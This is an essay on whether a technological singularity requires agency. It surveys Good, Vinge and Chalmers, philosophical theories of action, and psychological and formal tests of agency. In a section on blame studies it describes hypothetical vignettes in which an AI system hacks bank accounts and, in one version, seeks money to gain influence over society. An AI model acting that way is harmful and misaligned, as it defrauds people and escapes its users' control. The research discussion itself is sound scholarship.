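# Whether a technological singularity must involve agency

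## The question and the ideas it rests on

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast or so deep that earlier ways of predicting events fail. On the usual account, it results from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent systems build more intelligent systems, which in turn build even more intelligent ones. Writers on the subject mostly describe these systems as agents, meaning things with the capacity to act rather than merely cause or undergo events. A burglar who forces a door acts, for example, while a storm that floods a cellar only causes the flood. Philosophers disagree about what this capacity consists in, and it is also an open question whether a singularity requires agents.

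Suppose a machine has the goal of finding ever larger prime numbers. It works out that faster chips would help, so it designs them, persuades a manufacturer to make them, writes a better version of itself to run on them, and repeats the process. Within fifteen years, the by-products of this search have replaced most office workers and upset the balance of military power. Now suppose instead that there is a collection of programs, together as capable as that machine, that stay idle until somebody types in a question. A chip engineer asks for a better layout and gets one. A researcher asks how to improve the programs themselves, and the next collection can answer harder questions. After fifteen years, the effects on office work and military power are the same. A historian with only a list of the inventions and their dates could not tell the two worlds apart. However, the upheaval in the first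 world followed from the machine's goal of finding primes, while in the second the programs had no goals and the people using them wanted only chips and better programs.

### Good and Vinge

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

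This definition concerns only performance. It doesn't specify what the machine wants, or whether it wants anything, so it doesn't establish that a machine that could design a better one will do so. Some years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had left that step to people, who can put a machine to work on designing a better one once it is good enough. In the same passage he advised giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings", because whether the outcome was utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The loop doesn't need this aim to run, because people set the machine to work, but the aim affects how it ends.

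The later article has a similar division. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Only something that might refuse can be docile, so here he treats the machine as at least a possible agent. The philosopher David Chalmers ended his 2010 quotation of the passage just before this condition, and the argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on it.

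*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives agents, or at least minds, a much larger part. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called the singularity a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways to reach it, each of which results in an entity: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that without superhuman minds there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

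Vinge expected the change to be fast because machines could solve problems much faster than humans, and this reason does not depend on what the machines want. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run through the possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would widen the gap again. Natural selection, the slowest of the three, solves problems without any agent. Vinge also recalled an earlier use of the word "singularity". The physicist Stanislaw Ulam had described a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress and an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge noted that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect.

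Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compared the careful accounts published by then and found that they shared three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Agency is not one of them, although Eden describes the machine version of the scenario as the emergence of superintelligent agents or synthetic minds.

### Chalmers's argument

The fullest statement of the case is the one that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out in premises. He writes AI for artificial intelligence at least as great as an average human's, AI+ for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, for a system at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

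1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line carries the rider "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

Chalmers defends the opening premise by arguing that people will be able to copy the workings of the brain in a machine, and that evolution, which has no foresight, has already produced human intelligence. The step from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Sexual reproduction is not an extendible method, because improving it does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because engineers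 can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers points out that the method need not be extendible without limit, since a small finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+.

The last step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also gives a version without the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it names one measurable thing. In this version, G(x) is the degree to which a system x has some capacity, such as programming, and G′(x) is the highest degree of G in any system that x can create. Suppose that G′ is greater than G in our own case, and that G′ rises at least in proportion to G in the systems that follow. If the first new system has δ times our ability, with δ greater than 1, it can create one with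 at least δ times its own, and so on, so the nth generation has at least δⁿ times ours. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, as in Chalmers's illustration of how the thesis might fail, ability levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point and there is no explosion.

None of these quantities measures a goal or a wish. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, and by behaviour he means only a system's physical outputs. A program that prints a workable blueprint on request has the capacity he needs, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not printing it was an act. Chalmers can therefore answer the objection that designing something is acting, so whatever designs its successor is already an agent.

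Motivation does matter to the argument's condition that there be no defeaters. A capacity has no effect until something exercises it, and Chalmers holds that those able to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He therefore divides defeaters into situational ones, such as wars and shortages, and motivational ones, which he thinks are the most likely. People may decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems may decline to build successors. A system with no motives would also stop the loop, unless something outside the system kept it going. The prime-hunting machine has its own motive, while the question-answering programs depend on the motives of the researchers who keep asking. So the argument requires a motive, or something that serves the same function, at every step of the loop, but the motive need not be inside the machine.

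When Chalmers turns from whether a singularity will happen to how people might steer it, he starts to assume that AI systems have goals, desires and preferences, and that people can describe them as thinking, reasoning and making decisions. He calls this a working assumption and admits that it may be "a sort of anthropomorphism", since AI+ could be too foreign for such descriptions to be useful. He also mentions an AI that answers questions or carries out tasks but "lacks goals of its own", then sets it aside.

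Recent work focuses even more on rates of growth. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which yields faster and more numerous AI systems. This could lead to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so that mathematically the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. They expect frictions to bend any real curve into an S long before that. They think current systems are plausibly already contributing to the loop by creating or selecting better training data for the next ones. A system can do that without intending to produce a successor.

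### What "involve" and "must" can mean

The claim that a singularity involves agency may mean that an agent drives the change (the driver reading), that the change creates agents, whatever started it (the product reading), or that nobody could adequately describe the change without the concept of an agent (the description reading).

These claims are largely independent of one another. Evolution produced human agents, though no agent drove it. If a government deliberately handed its whole administration over to question-answering programs, an agent would have driven a change whose products are not agents. Demographers can project a population's growth with an equation even though its members make choices about having children, so the presence of agents in a process does not determine whether a description of it must mention them.

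The driver reading needs to be more precise before it is worth disputing. If ordinary people with ordinary purposes count as agents, nearly every change in technology has agents behind it, and the question-answering world has millions of them. The claim becomes interesting when it concerns an artificial agent, or an agent of any kind that aims at the upheaval itself. Vinge gives a reason to doubt that anyone has to aim at it. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. In his account, people take every step toward the upheaval without anyone aiming at it.

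The product reading also has difficulties. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) uses "posthuman" for a descendant of humans or their technology that has become nonhuman through technical change, and discusses the Borg of the *Star Trek* television series. The Borg collective has great cognitive powers, which emerge from networked "drones" whose individual capacities for reflection and agency the collective suppresses. It is not obvious whether such a change produces one large agent or only removes many small ones.

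"Must" has a logical sense and a practical one. It is logically possible for an aeroplane to cross the Atlantic without an engine, but an airline needs aeroplanes that have them. A single coherent counterexample, however unlikely, refutes a claim of logical necessity. So if the question-answering world is coherent, a singularity does not logically require an artificial agent to drive it. It could still be true, for reasons of engineering and economics, that every practicable route to a singularity involves artificial agents. They may work better or sell better, or somebody may build them anyway.

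Vinge and Chalmers both make claims of this practical sort. Vinge held that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able, so competition would favour unrestricted models. Chalmers doubts that capable systems without goals are feasible. He also expects any arrangement that relies on them to be unstable, since AIs with capacities like ours are likely to arrive eventually, if only through brain emulation. Both claims are forecasts about what people will build, so evidence can count against them, as it could not against a point of logic. The two senses also differ when the question is about how a singularity must be described. A complete physics might in principle describe one particle by particle, even if people living through it could predict nothing without talking of agents.

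### Agency and its neighbours

Much of the literature does not distinguish agency from intelligence. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, takes intelligent behaviour to be complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals. This definition leaves open whose goals these are, so it does not imply that every intelligent system is an agent, though it can be read as if it did. A route planner's output helps a driver reach Leeds, but the program need not have a goal of getting anywhere. Agency can also exist without much intelligence, since a toddler who grabs a biscuit is acting but would do badly at most intellectual tasks.

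Consciousness, or having experiences, is a separate idea. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. Their example is the leading chess programs, which pursue a goal very successfully and presumably feel nothing. A philosopher who holds that only conscious beings act will reject this example, but will still have to grant the intelligence explosion itself if Chalmers is right that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

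Personhood is a moral and legal status that carries rights and often duties. A dog that digs up a bone because it wants it is acting, but few legal systems treat the dog as a person. A newborn baby is a person, though it can do very little. When Chalmers assumes that AI+ systems will be "personlike", he means only that they think, reason and decide, and he leaves open what rights they would have.

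The dog, the toddler and the burglar each seem to do what they do partly because of something they want. The everyday notion of agency builds on this. An agent does things for reasons, because of what it believes, desires and intends. Causal theories of action take this "because" to mean cause and effect. To believe that the window is open is to take that to be true, to desire that it be open is to want it to be true, and to intend to open it is to have settled on making it true. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a content that a sentence can express. Roden considers posthumans who might have no propositional attitudes. He suggests that if their minds shared a rich form of thinking that did not pass through language, they might give up natural language and lose with it the capacity for such attitudes. They might still build things and change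 the world a good deal. Whether they would be acting depends on whether action requires belief and desire, or whether those are only the form it takes in human beings.

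## The everyday notion of agency

Suppose a bath overflows and brings down the ceiling of the flat below. The people downstairs will want to know who left the tap on, why she did it, whether she meant to, and whether she could have turned it off in time. They will also expect her to explain herself. These questions cover most of the everyday, or folk, notion of agency. In this notion, a deed belongs to a single doer who has reasons and an intention, controls what she does, and is answerable for it. Control means that she could have held back or acted differently. Being answerable means that other people may ask for her reasons and blame or praise her.

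In ordinary speech, something can count as an agent without meeting every item on the list. A toddler who grabs a biscuit wants something and has some control, but nobody expects him to justify it. A committee that closes a library is answerable, though it is not obviously a single doer. A waiter who drops a plate because somebody bumps into him has neither intention nor control, and most people would say that it happened to him. So whether a machine could act depends partly on which items are essential. Philosophers have concentrated on reasons and intention.

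### Actions and their causes

Donald Davidson's theory of action is the closest to the everyday picture. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) holds that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. Pro attitudes include moral principles, lasting tastes and passing whims. For example, a cook who adds sage to a stew wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it. Davidson calls this pair of attitude and belief the primary reason for the action, and claims that it also causes the action.

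The second claim was unpopular at the time. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, describes a consensus in 1963 that reasons could not be causes, and gives Davidson most of the credit for ending it. His main argument concerns the word "because". A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason why they did it. Suppose James wants to please his mother, knows that going to church would please her, and goes, but only to meet the organist. Both reasons make sense of the visit. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only the wish to meet the organist caused it. Other philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have held that explaining an action only means showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to him. That account would need another way to explain why James did not go to please his mother.

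Davidson also relied on the idea that an action is intentional only "under a description", a phrase Elizabeth Anscombe had made familiar in *Intention* (1957). In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson treated this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch intentionally, but he did not intentionally alert the prowler. Davidson therefore counted a person as the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description.

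Under this test, a person can be the agent of something done by mistake. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, who is Polonius, so killing Polonius is Hamlet's action even though he didn't intend to kill Polonius. Someone who tips out a cup of coffee thinking it is tea is the agent of the spill, but someone whose hand is jogged is not. By the same reasoning, a researcher who started an intelligence explosion by asking a program for a better chip layout would be the agent of starting it, even if she didn't intend to.

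Having the right belief and desire as causes is still not enough, because they can cause the right result in the wrong way. Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains. Davidson borrows one from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man wanted this death and his shot caused it, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, proposed that for an act to be intentional, events must roughly follow the agent's own reasoning about how to get the result, and the gunman's reasoning did not include the pigs.

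Davidson's own example is more difficult, because the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. They would have given him a reason to let go, and they cause him to do so, but he may never have chosen to let go and he does not do it intentionally. Requiring the belief and desire to first produce a desire to loosen his hold does not help, since that desire might also unnerve him into letting go. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

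Later causal theorists have tried requiring that the movement respond to the desire. If the climber had wanted to lower the man gently, a hand under his control would have let the rope out slowly, while a hand that slackened from nerves would have let go anyway. This requirement seems to sort the cases correctly, but responsiveness of this kind is very close to control, which is one of the things on the everyday list that the theory was supposed to explain in terms of beliefs, desires and causes.

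The difficulty also affects machines. Suppose that engineers looked inside the prime-hunting machine, found one state that worked like a desire for larger primes and another that worked like a belief that faster chips would help, and proved that these states caused the chip designs. The climber's desire and belief also caused his movement, so the engineers would still need to show that the machine's states caused the designs in the right way. Some critics object more generally that an account in which states cause movements leaves out the agent.

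### How people apply the notion

Psychologists have studied when people see things as agents. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living things, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

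The experiment shows that people can get an impression of agency from very little, so the impression alone is weak evidence that something is an agent. People may still be right when they readily ascribe agency. The triangles had no desires, but the film-makers moved them in ways that resemble a chase, so a viewer who reports a chase may be describing what the film depicts, as a reader of a comic strip does. A tendency to see agents everywhere would also produce correct answers wherever there were agents.

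Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner surveyed more than 2,000 people online for *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Respondents compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, and judged which of the two had more of a given capacity. The survey covered 18 capacities, and the answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience (including hunger, fear and pain) and agency (including self-control, memory and planning). Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience, and the baby the reverse. They gave the robot some agency and hardly any experience. Desire fell under experience, so agency in this sense leaves out one of the two states that Davidson's account of action requires.

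In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park whether the side effects of a decision were brought about intentionally. In his first story, a company chairman hears that a new programme will harm the environment, says he does not care about that, and approves it purely for profit. In the other version the programme will help the environment, and he is just as indifferent. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates classic experiments with AI systems as participants, gives Knobe's original figures. With 39 people in each group, 82 per cent of those given the harm version said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those given the help version said that he helped it intentionally. In a second story, about a lieutenant whose order puts soldiers in danger or takes them out of it, the figures were 77 and 30 per cent, with 21 people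 in each group.

The chairman's beliefs and desires are the same in both versions, except that he expects the environment to be harmed in one and helped in the other. He has no pro attitude towards either outcome, so on Davidson's account neither side effect should count as intentional. Most people agree that the help was unintentional but say that the harm was intentional. Disapproval may have distorted their judgement. Alternatively, "intentionally" may have two uses, one for predicting what people will do next and one for assigning blame, with a knowingly accepted harm counting as intentional only in the second. The percentages fit both explanations, and they give no reason to doubt that the chairman acted, since he intentionally approved the programme in both versions.

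### What people ascribe to AI systems

Research on machines also gives different results depending on what the researchers ask. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to rate, from 1 to 7, how far large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have each of 40 mental capacities. The answers formed three groups. Ratings averaged 4.60 for "cognitive" capacities, which included knowing, remembering and reasoning, 1.75 for "emotional" ones, which included having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will, and 1.12 for bodily ones such as feeling tired. An earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that most of a representative American sample attributed at least some conscious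 experience to ChatGPT.

If intention and belief scored near the average for their group, these participants thought that language models know things without believing anything. Most philosophers would call this impossible, because on the usual view knowing something requires believing it. But the participants may have used "know" as people do when they say that a satnav knows the way. In that case, their answers are evidence only that they think the system stores and uses information.

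Most of the participants had first watched a video of under five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion version rated the emotional group 2.15 on average, compared with 1.62 among everyone else. Chen and colleagues found the effect again in a second study of 604 people nine months later. The models were the same whichever video a person watched, so some of the variation in these ratings did not come from the models.

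People are much more generous to machines when asked about blame for a particular harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories in which an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. In the "low agency" version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the "medium" version, the user tells it only to make money, and the system chooses to hack. In the "high" version, the system also sets the goal, because it has worked out that money would increase its influence over society. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated the system and the user from 0 to 100. The rounded averages were as follows.

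| Version | Cause of the loss (AI / user) | Blame (AI / user) | Could foresee it (AI / user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| Medium | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| High | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

The blame ratings change greatly when the system chooses the means, and almost no further when it also chooses the goal. Yet many arguments about superintelligence depend heavily on whether a system has goals of its own. If these ratings are typical, ordinary judgements of blame are a poor guide to whether it does.

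Carro and Lagnado did not ask for ratings of intention, but in an earlier run of the medium story with 50 people, 26 per cent of the written explanations mentioned intention or foresight and 20 per cent mentioned autonomy. The stories also describe the system as deciding and inferring. A reader who accepts this description is judging how much blame a machine would deserve if it decided things, and might still deny that any real machine does. This may be why the blame ratings are so high even though participants in the video experiment gave such low ratings to the capacities grouped with intention.

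Participants also blamed people more than machines for the same act. In the original story, where a human told an AI system to make money and the system hacked, the system's blame score was 74 and the human's was about 50. In a version with the roles reversed, where the human chose to hack, the human's score was 94 and the system's was about 25. Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

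The everyday idea of a single doer is just as flexible. Carro and Lagnado told another 160 people that the AI system had two parts, a language model that interprets the request and plans the steps, and a tool that carries them out. In the medium story, these participants gave the tool 79 for blame and the model 70. They gave the user 28, compared with 50 from participants who had judged a single system, although the theft and the instruction were the same.

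These results make it hard to treat the everyday notion as one concept with a fixed list of conditions. People seem to use one standard when they ask what a thing can do, another when they ask what it wants or intends, and a third when they look for somebody to blame. A superintelligence could meet the first and third standards but not the second, so two people might agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it was an agent.

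### Agency as a relation

In *Agents Without Agency*, the social scientists Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw a more radical conclusion from this variation, that agency is a status parties give one another rather than a property of an individual. Whether something has this status depends on who is judging and in what setting. They use an analysis by the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility consists of controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability consists of being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having duties.

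Timaite and Castelle apply this analysis to six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six include control and design, but only one, by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, has any element of accountability, since his agents are expected to return favours. Timaite and Castelle think the concept is incoherent without accountability. They say that society licenses agents, much as California has granted and revoked permission for driverless cars. To test an AI product, they suggest asking whether a user would blame it for a failure, hold it answerable, or give it a gift and expect one back. They expect at least some of these questions to sound absurd at present.

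The participants who gave an AI system 74 out of 100 for blame did not find the first question absurd, although they had nothing at stake in rating a character in a story. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies gain from talk of AI agency because it moves blame from the company to the product. This worry is reasonable, but Carro and Lagnado found that participants still rated a developer as a major cause when it had skipped its safety tests. Mentioning the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI system largely unchanged.

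The relational account has more difficulty with a person who is alone. Suppose a castaway on an island that nobody else knows about builds a hut, notices that the wind gets in, and moves the door. She has beliefs, desires, intentions and control, but nobody is there to praise, blame or license her. If agency exists only between parties, she has none, which is hard to accept. A defender could answer that she learned to give and ask for reasons among other people and now holds herself to account. That answer works for the castaway but not for an octopus, which grows up without parents, lives mostly alone and still works out how to open a jar. The defender could say instead that others would treat the castaway as an agent if they met her, but they would do so because of abilities she already has on her own.

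In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, Chai and Railton (2025) define agency broadly enough to cover such cases. Their definition lists seven capacities of a system, such as representing its surroundings, pursuing goals and learning from results, each of which comes in degrees. They attribute a little agency even to a sponge larva, which swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, though nobody holds it to account.

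Timaite and Castelle show that ascriptions of agency vary with the observer and the setting, but this is compatible with both accounts. Agency could be a relation, like a debt, which cannot exist without a creditor, or a condition of the thing itself, like a fever, which a patient can have even if two doctors disagree about it. If ascriptions made something an agent, the companion video would have made language models slightly more agentic for the people who watched it. Timaite and Castelle could reply that agency is not a quantity, and that institutions, not individual viewers, grant it.

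The relational account is convincing about answerability, which requires somebody to answer to, so it is useful for deciding who should pay when an AI system causes harm. It is less convincing about the other features on the everyday list. Suppose the prime-hunting machine outlived everyone who could hold it to account and went on designing chips exactly as before. The relational account implies that it would stop being an agent when the last of them died, unless other machines took over that role, even though its workings and behaviour would not have changed.

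## Definitions and tests of agency

Several definitions of agency from philosophy, biology and computer science refer only to how a system behaves or is organised, so they would still apply to the prime-hunting machine after everyone who could hold it to account had died. These definitions differ even on whether a thermostat is an agent.

### Prediction, self-maintenance and degrees

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency through prediction, distinguishing three stances that people can take towards a system. On the physical stance, they predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. On the design stance, they assume that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. On the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Hardly anyone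 could predict a chess program's next move from the currents in its chips, but a decent player who assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. So the engineers studying the prime-hunting machine would not have to find a desire for larger primes inside it, or show that this desire caused the chip designs in the right way. Dennett thought that the behavioural patterns the stance picks out were objective, and that even Martians who could predict people from physics alone would be missing something if they overlooked these patterns.

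The stance also works much better on some things than on others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The stance works poorly on a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola, while Newton's laws do. It works well on a program that plays Go well, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than any mechanical description. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

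Biologists and philosophers in the enactive tradition, which traces mind back to the activity of living bodies, ask how a system keeps itself going. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of minimal agency with three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer does not have to draw the boundary.
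- **Normativity.** Because the system can fail to sustain itself, some things are good for it and others bad.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system regulates its exchange with its surroundings according to those norms, and is the source of this regulation.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain in *Transforming Agency* that a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its own parts and the membrane around them, which makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals poisonous. The bacterium also changes its own movement to reach the sugar. The asymmetry condition is needed for cases such as a nurse looking after a hospital patient, where the care serves the patient's norms but the nurse is the one acting.

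People often act against their biological interests, for example by working through the night on an essay. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that a person is also a network of habits, which sustains itself through use and has its own norms. Roden applies his related idea of functional autonomy to posthumans.

Both definitions can be read as giving a yes or a no. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, prefers a profile, in which a system has a level on each of five dimensions:

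- **Goal-directedness.** There are states that the system seeks in many situations and maintains against disturbance. Dung follows Dennett here, so it is enough that ascribing the goal helps people predict, understand or control the system. At a higher level, the system represents the value of outcomes and works out which action leads to the best one, instead of relying on habit.
- **Autonomy.** The system can start behaving without a prompt. At a higher level, it depends more on what it has learned than on what its designer put in.
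- **Efficacy.** Its behaviour changes the world without somebody else carrying out its wishes.
- **Planning.** It makes decisions that depend on one another over time. The minimum is a learned sensitivity to the value of a means to an end.
- **Intentionality.** It acts for reasons. Dung suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and endorse or revise them, would be sufficient.

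According to Dung, a system without even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, whatever its other abilities. One system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore cannot be ranked. The question-answering programs that produced a singularity in the earlier example might plan far better than a cat, but a cat hunts mice without being asked and catches them itself.

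The choice of dimensions is open to dispute. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, lists eight, including embodiment and how well a system's parts work together. Crook roughly estimates that a program that recommends videos scores high on goal-directedness and on the coordination of its parts, but very low on embodiment. Dung's list of five doesn't count having a body in itself, so the same program would look closer to an animal on Dung's list than on Crook's. Dung defends the five dimensions as useful, and says their usefulness could be evidence that they capture what agency is, or could simply be the point of having an account of agency.

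### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of hypotheses. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually chooses the best action for that goal, with some rate of error. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is the probability that the observer gives it before seeing any behaviour. If M_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses together gave to the observed behaviour, M_d is the same for the devices, and the two families start out equally probable, then by Bayes' rule:

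P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose a walker on a grid takes ten steps, each of them along a shortest path to a well. The agent hypothesis is that he wants to reach the well, and it gives each of these steps a probability of 0.9. The device hypothesis is that he moves at random in one of four directions, which gives each step 0.25. The observer thinks random movement much likelier to begin with, and sets the priors at 0.01 for the agent and 0.99 for the device. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the ten steps gives:

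- Agent: 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0035
- Random device: 0.99 × 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000094

The odds are about 3,700 to 1 for the agent. Each step multiplies them by 3.6, so the prior soon matters very little. After ten steps, an observer who started with a prior of 1 in 100,000 for the agent would still favour it by nearly 4 to 1.

Another possible device is a lookup table that lists the ten steps in order. It predicts every step with certainty, so its score equals its prior. One of the priors that Orseau and colleagues consider is 2^-ℓ, where ℓ is the description length in bits. Naming one of four directions takes two bits, so the table takes 20, and its prior is 2^-20, about one in a million. The agent outscores both the table and the random device by about the same margin. If the observer instead gives the table a prior of 0.01 and lowers the random device's prior to compensate, the table outscores the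 agent by about 2.9 to 1.

The walker took the same steps in both calculations, and only the prior changed. Some priors are still better justified than others. There are more than a million possible tables of ten steps, and at most a hundred of them could have a prior of 0.01, so an observer who thought of this table only after watching the walk could not justify the higher figure. An observer who had seen an engineer load the table into a walking robot could justify it, because the prior would then reflect a fact about the walker, though not one visible in the ten steps.

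More evidence would help distinguish the agent from this table, which predicts nothing about an eleventh step and would send the walker to the same place if somebody moved the well. It would not help with a much larger table that had an entry for every position of the walker and the well, and the same error rate as the agent. Both hypotheses would then give every walk the same probability, so the prior odds would not change. The test can therefore establish that the walker is not moving at random, but it can only compare an agent with a device that behaves identically by the lengths of their descriptions, which depend on the language the observer uses. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

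The results of their own experiments also depended on which hypotheses the observer considered. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypotheses won easily. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses won by more than 900 to 1, and they also won when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. In another run, the triangle changed its target partway. The agent hypotheses won by an enormous margin if they allowed for changes of goal, but lost to the device hypotheses if they did not.

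### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions based on the available information, if its actions had different effects. The definition considers what a system would have done in other circumstances because something can have the effect an agent would want without being an agent. For example, a rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, as an agent trying to stop the flow would want, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

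Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns about the change over repeated trials, and starts choosing left, passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always went right would have done just as well before the change, but it would fail.

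The test also distinguishes goals from means. The live mouse would change its policy if the ice became much more slippery, because its position affects whether it eats. If the experimenter made the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse was, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice. But it responds to changes in the cheese's location even if the cheese affects nothing else. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the cheese as the goal and the position as a means. They classify the mouse's choice as a decision because the mouse would stop adapting its policy if the choice had no effects.

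They turn these checks into an algorithm and prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies every decision and goal. One assumption is that agents always choose the best available policy, though people don't always do so. Another is that the experimenter can make the system aware of each change. This is easy with people, who can be told, but it is unclear what would count as telling a thermostat.

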